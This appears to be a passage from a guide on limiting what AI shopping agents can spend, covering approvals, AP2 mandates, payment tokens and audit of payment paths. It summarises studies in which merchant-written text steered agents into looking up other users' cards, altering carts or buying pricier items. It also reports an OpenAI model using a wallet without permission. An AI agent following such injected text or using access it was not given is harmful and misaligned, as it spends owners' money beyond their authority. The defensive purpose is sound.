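A purchase order is a company's written record of what it has agreed to buy, from whom and at what price. Suppose the toner company issues one for two office chairs at $190 in total. When the supplier's invoice arrives, the bookkeeper compares it with the purchase order and a record of what the supplier delivered. Accountants call this a three-way match. If only one chair came, or the invoice is for $290, the bookkeeper holds the payment until someone explains the difference.

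The match stops a bad payment here because the company pays after delivery. When the agent buys toner by card, the shop usually collects the money before delivering it. The match then only reveals a problem after payment, and the company has to fix it with a return or a dispute.

| Rule | Card purchase | Invoice paid by bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Team budget | Stops it, if the issuer or the company's server applies the budget | Stops it, if someone checks the budget before releasing the payment |
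| Approved suppliers | Stops it, if the card works only at those merchants | Stops it, if the bank or a second person rejects other payees |
| Approval above a threshold | Stops it, if the agent gets no usable card until someone approves | Stops it, if the bank waits for the approval |
| Match of order, delivery and invoice | Usually finds it afterwards | Stops it |
| Receipt | Finds it afterwards | Finds it afterwards |

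Matching documents is only useful if they come from different sources. If the agent writes the purchase order for chairs, marks them as delivered after reading an email, and enters the invoice, all three records will agree even if the chairs don't exist. A person should approve the order, and whoever opens the boxes should record the delivery. For software, which has no delivery to record, someone can compare the invoice with the number of employees who use the software.

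Receipts have a similar weakness, because an agent that leaves a purchase out of its report can leave out the receipt too. The reviewer should therefore start from the issuer's list of charges and look for a receipt for each one.

A later check can still limit losses if it happens often enough. With a $2,000 monthly cap and a review at the end of the month, a compromised agent can spend the full $2,000 before anyone looks. A $500 weekly cap, with a review just before each reset, gives the owner a chance to freeze the card after about $500. Many companies still do this work by hand, and American Express (2025) found that only 34% of the executives it surveyed had automated their reconciliation and reporting.

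### Who can act as the second approver

In dual approval, one party prepares a payment and a different one releases it. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs required two approvals or a callback (confirmation by phone) for outgoing payments. The figure combines the two controls, so it doesn't show how many companies require a second approver.

Among employees, dual approval works because a fraudster has to fool or recruit two people. An agent can prepare the payment, but the second approver has to be independent of it. As with debit exceptions, an agent fooled by a fake invoice will approve its own payment. A second copy of the agent will probably make the same mistake, since it runs on the same model and reads the same invoice. A person who sees only the agent's summary isn't independent either, because the summary may describe a $190 payment to the furniture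 supplier while the transfer goes to someone else's account.

A different automated reviewer can help if it sees the actual payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026) gave 15 language models a set of harmful actions to approve or refuse. The models refused 30% of them when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a summary built from the action itself. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much such summaries would help people.

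Some changes should have a second approver whatever the amount. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recommends independent confirmation whenever anyone adds a payee or changes a payee's bank details, because one false account number can redirect every later payment to that supplier. Eftsure sells payment verification, but Nacha suggests similar controls. When calling a supplier to confirm a change, the approver should use a number already on file. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup approved about $25 million in transfers after a video call on which everyone else was an AI-generated fake, according to Eftsure.

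### Confirming a payment on a separate device

Banks faced a version of this problem in the late 2000s, when malware such as Zeus worked inside customers' logged-in banking sessions and could show one payment on the screen while sending another. One-time codes gave little protection because they proved that the customer was present but not which payment the customer had approved.

Some banks responded with transaction signing. In the German system chipTAN, a separate card reader shows the customer the recipient and the amount, then produces a code that works only for that payment. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules for remote payments now require a similar link between the code and the payment. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

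An agent sits between the owner and the bank, much as that malware did, and it often writes the text the owner reads. The bank or issuer should therefore send the approval request to a phone the agent can't reach, and take the details from the payment itself. For a bank transfer, the request should show the last digits of the account number. The owner should compare these with a saved supplier record, not with the invoice, because the agent has just handled it.

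The second screen helps only if the owner reads it. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) analyzes a system for confirming web payments on a second device. The system is secure even when an attacker controls one of the two devices, provided users check the payment details. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the first device can alter a payment, and the user will confirm the altered version on the second.

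In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trustworthy confirmation on the agent's own computer, but the tests assumed that an attacker couldn't change what that computer displayed. Accurate details in the confirmation are enough to expose a deceived agent's mistake. The second device matters when an attacker has taken over the computer and could 
falsify those details.

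### Approvals in Link's wallet for agents

The agent wallet mentioned earlier, which issues one-time cards, is part of Link, Stripe's consumer service for storing cards and bank accounts. About 200 agents use Link, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. When the wallet launched, Stripe required the user to review each request and said it planned to add spending limits and let agents make purchases without further approval.

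Link's current rules are less clear. According to its help page in late November 2026, Link still required a passkey, face scan or fingerprint for every purchase and didn't accept a password. But in early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also offered users the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest." This option may be new or limited to certain agents. Users should check which rule applies to their agent before assuming that every purchase will need their approval.

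Link describes the user's approval as covering only the amount, and holds the user responsible even if the agent buys a different product. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent writes the purchase description that the user reads. When the agent requests a virtual card, it also supplies the seller's name and web address. The seller's name is more reliable when the agent requests a payment token, because Link then identifies the seller itself.

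Other parts of Link's design are stricter. If the price rises after approval, the agent has to ask again, and unanswered requests expire without a purchase. Link also limits spending per transaction, per day and per 30-day period.

According to Stripe, users of Meta's agent Muse approve the total for a purchase in the same chat where they talk to the agent. This is convenient, but someone who had taken over the chat software might be able to change what the user sees. Approving the request in Link's own app, on a phone that the agent can't control, would be safer.

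### Choosing an approval threshold

The toner company's owner doesn't want the work of approving every purchase, so the owner could review only those above a threshold. Suppose the agent makes 20 purchases totaling $1,630 in a normal month: eight at $30, six at $75, four at $140 and two at $190.

| Approval needed above | Approvals in a normal month | Normal spending without approval | Orders a compromised agent needs to spend $2,000 without approval |
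|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12 | $240 | 40 |
| $100 | 6 | $690 | 20 |
| $200 | 0 | $1,630 | 10 |

The $200 threshold has no effect here because the card already declines anything larger. The $50 threshold leaves only $240 unreviewed while the agent behaves normally, but a compromised agent could place 40 orders of $50 and spend the whole $2,000 without approval. A lower threshold would force it to place more orders to spend the same amount, which someone may notice, but wouldn't reduce the amount at risk.

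A cumulative threshold reduces the amount a compromised agent can spend without approval. The owner could require approval for any purchase that is above $100 or would take the month's unapproved spending past $700. A normal month would still need six approvals, because the smaller purchases total $690, which is below the threshold. A compromised agent could place seven $100 orders, but the eighth would need approval.

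With a $50 threshold and a $250 cumulative threshold, the agent needs 12 approvals in a normal month and can spend at most $250 without asking. The six extra approvals reduce that unreviewed amount by $450, which is worthwhile for a single agent if the owner really checks each request. A company with ten such agents would get 120 requests a month instead of 60, and might do better with the higher threshold.

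The cumulative total should cover all the agent's cards and suppliers, or the agent could stay below the threshold on each one. As with card caps, a total for the last 30 days is safer than one that resets each calendar month.

The approval also has to come before checkout, since a person can't answer within the two seconds Stripe gives a company's server to respond. When an order needs approval, the program that creates single-use cards can wait for the owner's answer and then create a card capped at the approved amount. It should also add every order to the running total as it creates the card.

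### How carefully people review repeated requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Studies of people supervising agents suggest that an approval step catches fewer mistakes than owners might expect.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it. One group of 34 had to approve or reject every action, and they approved 40% of those outside the task. Twelve accepted $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 11 accepted a $25 airport lounge pass.

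Another group first set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked for permission, they approved 67% of the actions outside the task. The comparison between the groups is uncertain because the second group saw requests only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask."

The experiment involved no real money, and people may be more careful with their own money. But the experiment took only about 11 minutes on average, so long-term fatigue can't explain the results. Some participants may have approved the extras because they seemed useful, without considering whether they had asked for them.

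An owner who knows that the agent should never buy something should block it rather than have the agent request approval each time. For example, if a shop adds a $12 protection plan to a $180 toner order, a card limited to office suppliers can't block the addition, but a single-use card capped at $180 can decline the higher total.

Evidence from programming agents is even less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software site, describes a more direct test in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

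Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it used them to justify making automated review the default. Dangerous commands are also harder to recognize than a wrong payee or amount. An owner who handles 12 requests a month may never review enough of them to become as careless as the testers did, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

Other research helps explain why. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

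The owner can receive fewer approval requests by approving a monthly shopping list that gives the supplier, item and highest price for each order. Software outside the agent then lets matching orders through and sends only the exceptions to the owner. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than single requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

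In PYMNTS's *Three Strategies to Reduce Payments Friction Before Revenue Suffers*, 85% of the finance chiefs surveyed said that reducing manual approvals would improve both speed and security. The gain in security depends on whether the automated checks that replace those approvals have their own information, since a check that relies on the agent's description would repeat the agent's mistakes.

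### A cheaper quote from a supplier no one approved

Suppose the shopping list allows $180 for toner from the usual shop, and the agent finds the same toner for $140 at a shop the company has never used. PYMNTS points out that approval to buy from a named supplier doesn't cover a cheaper quote from a different seller. The $140 order is therefore outside the approval, even though it is below the approved price and well within the card's cap.

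There is a reasonable case for letting the agent switch, since finding lower prices is part of its job. If the new shop is fake, the company loses $140 and still has to buy the toner for $180. At these prices, switching saves money on average if the chance of a fake shop is below about 22%, and most online shops are genuine.

That calculation doesn't hold for a deceived agent, which may be looking at a shop a scammer built to attract it. A low price is an obvious lure for an agent told to save money. An approval threshold won't catch the order either, because the scammer can set the price below it.

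The owner should therefore require approval for the first order from any new supplier, whatever the amount. The agent can prepare the comparison, but a person should look up the shop independently, check that it sells the same product, and compare prices with delivery and return costs included. If the shop passes, the owner can approve one order and add the shop to the supplier list after the toner arrives. The agent can accept a lower price from a listed supplier without new approval if the item is the same.

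## Using signed purchase mandates and single-merchant tokens

Card issuers never receive the owner's instructions, so payment firms are now adding controls that send some of those instructions along with the payment.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The retailer may even have received a valid access token, because the user approved the connection weeks earlier.

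Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that current payment systems can't establish whether the user authorized a particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, or who is accountable if something goes wrong. AP2 addresses these gaps with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and any later change to the record invalidates the signature.

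### Who signs and checks each mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The merchant supplies the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for the purchase. The user reviews and approves a mandate on a screen called the "trusted surface", which no language model may run.

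Each purchase needs two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment:

| Record | What it covers | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The items and the price | The merchant | The merchant, when the agent returns it with a mandate |
| Checkout mandate | Permission to place the order | The user's side, or the agent within limits the user approved | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | Permission to pay a given amount to a given payee | The user's side, or the agent within limits the user approved | The credential provider and sometimes the card network |

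Suppose the toner company's owner is present when the agent orders $180 of toner. The shop signs a checkout that lists the toner and the price. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, and the trusted surface shows them to the owner for approval. Each mandate contains a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for that order. The shop then compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its processor takes the payment. If someone changes the order to $290 after the owner approves it, the hashes no longer match and the purchase should fail.

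When the owner will be absent, the trusted surface collects approval in advance for an "open" mandate, which contains limits instead of a finished order. The open mandate names the agent's public key, so another agent that copies the mandate can't use it. The agent later assembles an order and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The shop and the credential provider check that the order stays within the owner's limits. If the shop isn't sure what the owner wants, it can require the owner to come back and confirm. This version suits the toner company, whose owner doesn't want to approve each purchase.

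AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows the trusted surface to be part of the shopping agent's own app, as long as that part runs on fixed code. As with other approvals, the bank's or wallet's app on a phone the agent can't reach is safer. To protect the agent's signing key, AP2 suggests that fixed code check each closed mandate and then sign it, so the language model never handles the key.

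### The limits a mandate can carry

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, the payees, the payment method, the date, the number of purchases and the total budget. An open payment mandate for the company's usual shop could include these:

```
{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 20000}
{"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
 "allowed": [{"id": "shop_1", "name": "Office supply shop"}]}
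{"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
 "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 10}
{"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "USD", "max": 2000.00}
```

The credential provider can check the $200 maximum and the payee from the current payment alone. To enforce the budget and the number of purchases, it has to keep a record of earlier payments under the same mandate.

AP2's amount range is in cents, so 20000 means $200, although one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A developer who enters a $2,000 budget in cents, as 200000, could authorize $200,000 if the credential provider reads the number as dollars.

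AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on merchants and items. The owner can list acceptable product IDs and a quantity, and the order must match exactly. A mandate for one toner cartridge would not cover headphones, or toner with an extra cable. Neither a card cap nor a category code can make that distinction. One list can't cover several orders, so the agent needs a new checkout mandate for each order.

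The merchant checks the item list, which helps when an honest merchant receives an order from a deceived agent. It gives little protection against a dishonest merchant, who can skip the check. The amount and payee limits are stronger because the credential provider checks them separately. But AP2 lets one company fill several roles, and a merchant can be its own credential provider, so the owner should use a provider that is independent of the merchants.

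### Three ways merchant text steered the agents

Merchants write the product descriptions that an agent reads before any mandate is complete. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) was an early test of this weakness, with ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested it on a larger scale. They ran Google's sample version of AP2 without changing its code, using fictional users and payment details. The user and the agent were honest, and a dishonest merchant controlled only its own product text and carts.

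Merchant text caused three kinds of failure, each of which exploited a different missing check:

| What the agent did | Missing check | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up another user's payment methods | Whether the account belonged to the user who was signed in | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Built a cart that differed from the listing | Whether the items, prices and payee matched what the merchant had displayed | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
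| Chose a more expensive product | Whether the user wanted to pay more than the cheapest match | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63–81% |

The rates for the first two failures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in Google's sample. The 73.3% comes from the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, merchant text changed the choice of product in only 23.3% of trials.

These results are for a persistent attacker, not for ordinary product pages. Louck and colleagues refined the text over three rounds, which raised the first rate from 32% to 90% and the second from 14% to 56%. The agent's lookups revealed only descriptions of cards, such as the brand and last four digits, not full card numbers. No person reviewed the carts. A user who was present might notice an extra item or a higher price, though the participants in Yan's experiment approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their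 tasks. A more expensive product at its normal price would be harder to notice.

The rate of the third failure varied widely between models. It ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the more expensive product in 41.1% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 1.2%. Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's price nor its capability reliably predicted its resistance. An owner can pick a model that did well in such tests, but the next version may not do as well.

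AP2 doesn't cause this weakness. The merchant's added text steered two unrelated systems for running agents just as easily, in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. Without that text, neither failed in any of 30 trials. Google's consumer assistant followed the most effective text in all 12 trials when it fetched the merchant's page itself. An agent that shops with an ordinary virtual card faces the same problem and lacks AP2's signed limits.

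### A defense that blocks two of the failures

Louck and colleagues also built a defense called A-VIP. To protect payment methods, it stops the agent from choosing whose account to look up, and the agent instead receives a single-use token tied to the signed-in user. They note that a correct access check at the credential provider would also stop the agent from seeing another user's cards.

To protect the cart, A-VIP saves the listing as the merchant displayed it and compares it with the order. It rejects changed prices, excess quantities, unexpected payees and items that weren't in the listing. In the tests, these checks blocked the lookups and altered carts without rejecting any legitimate purchase. They don't judge whether text is suspicious, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

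The same checks accepted all 68 carts in which the merchant had steered the agent to a more expensive product, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP can only refer such cases to the user. When the user hasn't set a budget, it asks for confirmation if the chosen product costs more than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but also all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user hadn't set a budget. It flagged none of the eight legitimate requests that included a budget.

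Louck and colleagues recommend setting a budget to avoid unnecessary questions, and write that this doesn't reduce the protection. That seems too optimistic when the budget is well above the expected price. If the company buying toner allows $200 and a merchant steers the agent from a $140 cartridge to a $190 one, the rule as described wouldn't trigger a question to the owner, and the company would overpay by $50. A maximum of $145 for that order would prevent this, but to set it, the owner has to know roughly what toner costs.

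Google accepted the report about payment methods as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper came out. It was still reviewing the findings about product choice.

### The sample agent with no constraints

Google supplies two sample shopping agents with AP2. Louck and colleagues found that the agent for purchases made while the user is present creates both mandates without any constraints. The software that checks constraints treats an empty list as having no violations. The agent for purchases made while the user is absent sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees.

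This difference makes some sense, because a user who is present can approve the exact order. But the user is then the only check on the agent's choices. If a developer copied this sample and later let the agent buy without approval, neither the user's review nor the mandate would limit its purchases.

To see what completed constraints would have blocked, Louck and colleagues applied them to manipulated purchases from 27 models:

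| Manipulation | Cases | Result with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised above the displayed price | 534 | A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all of them |
| Extra item added without changing the total | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them; a generous one would not |

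AP2's item list should rule out the extra items, but the merchant is responsible for checking that list, and in these cases the merchant was the attacker. An owner should therefore ask whoever runs the agent for a completed mandate and check that it includes a payee list and a maximum close to the expected price.

### A $50 purchase authorized up to $80

A purchase mandate's constraints don't help if the agent fills in the wrong ones. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while the user is away.

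The agent has a helper program, also based on a language model, that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. An update has loosened the helper's instructions, so it now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need extra room, and quotes a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out the payee list. The helper raises no warning. The trusted surface presents the higher limit as room for checkout costs, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The signatures are valid and the price is within the signed limit, so the later checks pass.

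Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the language model, that compares the mandate with the user's stated limit. Information from a merchant should never justify raising a limit or removing a restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, warn when there is no payee list, and block the signing of any mandate above the user's limit. A control outside AP2 would also help. If a separate program had issued a single-use card capped at $50, the issuer would have declined the $80 charge.

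The camera case is part of a wider analysis of AP2 version 0.2 that catalogs 48 threats. To score severity, the analysis averages two ratings out of 10, a standard security rating and a rating of how much the use of agents adds to the danger. It then multiplies the average by 0.97 because the threats come from demonstrations, not attacks on live systems. False information that reaches an agent before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2. Eight threats have a high score, meaning 7 or more, in at least one type of deployment.

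The scores assume nobody has added defenses, and Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. The catalog is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how often attacks will succeed. Several threats are outside the owner's control. In one demonstration, a competing merchant on a shared platform could use functions reserved for the credential provider, because the provider checked which connection a request came from but not the sender's role. The owner can't fix this with a tighter mandate, but can ask a provider how it separates its customers.

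### When AP2's limit on losses holds

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It accepts that an agent may choose a bad product, but argues that checking the constraints keeps the worst-case damage "strictly bounded".

Limiting the loss from a deceived agent is a sensible aim, and the same reasoning supports a card cap. A mandate limits an individual payment if it contains the owner's real limits and an honest company checks them. If the toner company's mandate names one shop and a $200 maximum, a deceived agent can waste up to $200 on the wrong product there, but it can't use that mandate to pay a scammer's account or spend $900. A mandate with no constraints sets no limit. Mandates also don't cover what happens before they exist, such as looking up another user's cards.

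AP2 is weaker against repeated purchases. An agent is supposed to wait for a signed rejection of its previous attempt before reusing an open mandate, but a hijacked agent can ignore that rule. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If none of them does, an agent could place ten $200 orders before the mandate expires and spend $2,000.

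A limit on the number of purchases may close this gap, because the credential provider has to count payments to enforce it. A short expiry, such as the one hour in AP2's sample mandate, also helps. The owner should still keep the $200 and $2,000 limits on the card itself, so that the issuer declines excess charges if the mandate checks fail.

Mandates also don't restrict purchases that don't require them. In the shirt example, a retailer that uses AP2 should refuse the order because the user never approved a mandate to buy. But an agent with an ordinary card number could still buy the shirt from a retailer that doesn't use AP2.

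### What a signature proves afterwards

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key to approve a particular record and that nobody has changed the record since. The matching hashes connect the payment to the order. If the toner company signed for one $180 cartridge and the shop charged for two, the records would show the difference.

A signed mandate wouldn't show that the agent chose well or that the owner understood the mandate. In the camera case, the signed record lists the user's limit as $80, which supports the merchant's side in a dispute, and omits the original limit of $50. An owner should keep a dated copy of the instructions somewhere the agent can't change them.

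A signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. AP2 lets merchants and credential providers accept a signature from the user's own credential or from an agent provider they trust. With a provider's signature, the evidence that the user approved depends on the provider's systems and records. When the user is absent, the agent signs the final order, so the signature shows only that the agent used its authority, and someone still has to compare the order with the limits the user approved.

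Mastercard has a related system, Verifiable Intent, that produces proof of what a user authorized. Louck and colleagues classify it as a tool for resolving disputes after a purchase, not for preventing bad purchases.

### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens have a narrower purpose: they let a seller charge a card without receiving its number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token as a limited reference to a stored payment method. It works for one seller, up to a maximum amount. If the agent sends a $180 token to the toner shop, a thief who copies it can't use it at an electronics shop.

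Unlike a card's cap, the token's maximum also applies at capture, according to Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*. A seller with a $180 token therefore shouldn't be able to use it to collect $216 for the same order.

These limits protect the owner from the seller better than from the agent. In Stripe's description, the agent creates the token and chooses the seller and the maximum, and the sample request uses the account's secret key. A compromised agent with that key could create a $900 token for a dishonest seller. The separate program that issues single-use cards could instead create the tokens after checking the seller and the amount. In Link's wallet, a person's approval can serve as that check. Businesses can also create a token from a Stripe-issued card, and the card's own limits should then apply to the payment too.

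An expiry time is optional in the technical reference, so the program should always set one. On a platform that hosts many sellers, the token may need an extra identifier to restrict it to the right seller. The program should also leave off the option that lets a seller save the payment method for later purchases.

The agent's side can revoke a token at any time, which prevents new payments but doesn't return money the seller has already collected. Stripe sends a notice to the agent's side when a seller uses a token, and the owner should receive a copy directly.

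Shared Payment Tokens work only with sellers whose systems accept them, and Stripe describes the seller's side of the feature as a private preview. To buy from a shop with an ordinary card form, the agent still needs a single-use card.

### Agent tokens from Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard offer tokens that agents can use at many sellers. These network tokens stand in for card numbers, and the card network converts them back when a payment arrives. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe's Viraj Gupta explains that Stripe gets a token from one of the networks after a customer authorizes an agent, and that the token's scope follows "the customer's intent". The agent can then use the token with any seller that accepts agentic payments on that network.

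| Credential | Where the agent can use it | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use card | Any shop that accepts the card | Whoever creates the card |
| Shared Payment Token | One seller | Whoever creates the token |
| Network agent token | Any participating seller | Depends on the network and the company that arranges the token |

Using one token with many sellers is convenient for an agent that compares shops, but it also gives a deceived agent more places to spend unless the scope includes a list of sellers. "The customer's intent" could mean a precise product and price or a general permission to buy office supplies. Before relying on such a token, an owner should ask whether the network enforces a maximum amount, a list of sellers and an expiry date, and who can change these limits.

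Mastercard's product for these purchases is Agent Pay. Ed McLaughlin, the company's technology chief, says in an interview reported in Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that the key is knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants people to be able to refuse a purchase if an agent goes rogue.

Umoh points out that an agent could stay within its budget and still book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. The toner company's agent could buy a $180 cartridge that doesn't fit the printer. A token limited to the right shop and amount would allow that purchase, but an AP2 mandate that lists the exact cartridge would prevent it if the shop checks the list and the owner, not the agent, chose the product ID.

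## Finding the payment paths that the limits miss

A card cap limits charges to one card, and a purchase mandate limits orders at shops that check mandates. Neither stops the agent from ordering toner with the office manager's card or running up a cloud bill that arrives next month. The owner therefore needs a list of every way the agent could cause money, or anything worth money, to leave the company.

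The list of payment paths should include access that nobody gave the agent. When OpenAI's research model couldn't get free test tokens, it used a wallet without permission.

### Listing the paths

The owner can build the list in five steps:

1. List the cards, logins, tokens and keys the agent holds, with the most that each could pay.
2. Look for credentials it could find. Sign in to its computer under the account it uses, and search the files, shared folders, mailbox and saved browser passwords it can open.
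3. List the online accounts where the company has stored a card or bank details. Check which ones the agent can enter, including any where its browser is still signed in.
4. List the credit it could use or obtain, such as suppliers that invoice later, services that bill for usage, overdrafts, and installment loans at checkout.
5. List the people and other agents that might pay if it asked, such as the bookkeeper, the bank's call center or an agent that books travel.

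The owner should then go through the past 13 months of bank and card statements, enough to include annual renewals, and consider whether the agent could have caused each payment. Statements don't show gift card balances, loyalty points or store credit, so the owner has to look for those separately.

Suppose the toner company's owner expects to find two paths, the agent's virtual card and the $400 bank account. The search also turns up the office manager's card saved in a browser, a cloud service key in a shared folder, and an account with the furniture supplier that allows 30 days to pay. The owner can fix the first two immediately by deleting the saved card, replacing the key in case the agent has already copied it, and storing the new key where the agent can't open it. Running the agent on a separate computer, under its own user account, leaves fewer saved cards and keys for it to find.

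### Which controls cover which paths

The table assumes the set-up described so far: a card with $200 and $2,000 limits, a filter that returns unlisted debits, a restricted login to the $400 account, and a monthly review of the bank's and issuer's records. "Stopped" means the payment fails, "capped" means it can go through up to a limit, "recorded" means someone can find it afterwards, and "untouched" means the control has no effect.

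| Path | Card limits | Debit filter | Restricted bank login or token | Expense rules and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase on the agent's card | Capped | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
| Transfer the agent sends from the $400 account | Untouched | Untouched | Capped | Stopped, if a second person must release it |
| Debit by a stranger who has the account number | Untouched | Stopped | Untouched | Recorded |
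| Payment with a card or password the agent finds | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
| Order charged to a card stored with a merchant | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
| Cloud usage billed later | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
| Goods ordered on trade credit | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Recorded |
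| Payment an employee makes at the agent's request | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped, if the second approver checks it independently |
| Purchases by several agents | Capped for each agent | Untouched | Capped for each login | Recorded |
| Leaked data | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

A card limit or debit filter may block payment of a cloud bill or a supplier's invoice, but the company still owes the money, so both rows are marked "untouched". Purchase mandates would add a second cap in the first row, at shops that check them.

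For the payment paths in five rows, a record is the only protection. Those paths need their own limits, set by the merchant, cloud provider, supplier or wallet where the spending happens.

### Permitted purchases that do harm

A purchase can be within every limit and still do harm out of proportion to its price. For example, a $30 remote-access program could let an outsider into the company's computers, and an inexpensive purchase from a seller in a sanctioned country could break the law. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* advises financial firms to catch purchases that may violate sanctions by combining a merchant's category code with its location, internet address and shipping data. A small company can get much of the same protection from a list of approved merchants.

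Several harmless purchases can also add up to something the owner never wanted. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) review payments that agents make over blockchains, which are shared ledgers that record transfers without a bank, in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*. They explain that authorization rules apply to one payment at a time, limiting its amount or recipient for example, whereas the owner's intention usually covers the whole series. An agent can therefore violate that intention by how it repeats, splits or times payments, even though each one is valid.

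Suppose the toner company's owner wants one $180 cartridge a month and expects the agent to ask before buying furniture. The agent could order the cartridge 11 times, for $1,980, without reaching either card limit. It could buy a $900 desk as five $180 parts. It could also place its orders the day after the monthly review, so nobody would look at them for weeks.

The argument applies to cards as well as blockchains, but Zhang and colleagues overstate part of it. They write that authorization policies do not capture cumulative spending, yet their own survey includes wallets with cumulative limits, and a card's monthly cap is also a cumulative limit. Such limits bound the total but don't distinguish 11 identical cartridges from 11 different things the office needs.

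They also point out that an owner usually gives permission in advance, and that nobody reconsiders the purpose as the payments continue. They propose judging each payment against the agent's history, including how much it has spent, how often and with whom, and tightening or withdrawing its permission when its behavior changes. KPMG lists some changes to look for: bursts of small purchases, activity at all hours, and unusual actions soon after the agent has read an outside email or web page.

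As a simple version of this, the toner company could have the program that creates single-use cards hold any second toner order within 30 days until the owner approves it. This would sometimes delay a replacement for a damaged cartridge. The check also depends on the agent describing the order truthfully, so someone still has to compare the receipts.

### Cards stored with merchants

Many shops save a customer's card so that the next order takes one click. An agent signed in as the owner can use that card without seeing its number, and the limits on the agent's own card don't apply. If the saved card has a $5,000 limit, the agent can spend up to $5,000 at that shop.

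The shop's records may not show whether the customer or an agent placed the order. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) acknowledges that agents currently sign in with the customer's own credentials, which mixes their purchases with the customer's in the order history.

The most direct remedy is to open a separate account for the agent at each shop and store only its capped card there. The owner should also remove the company's other cards from accounts the agent can access, change the passwords and sign out every device.

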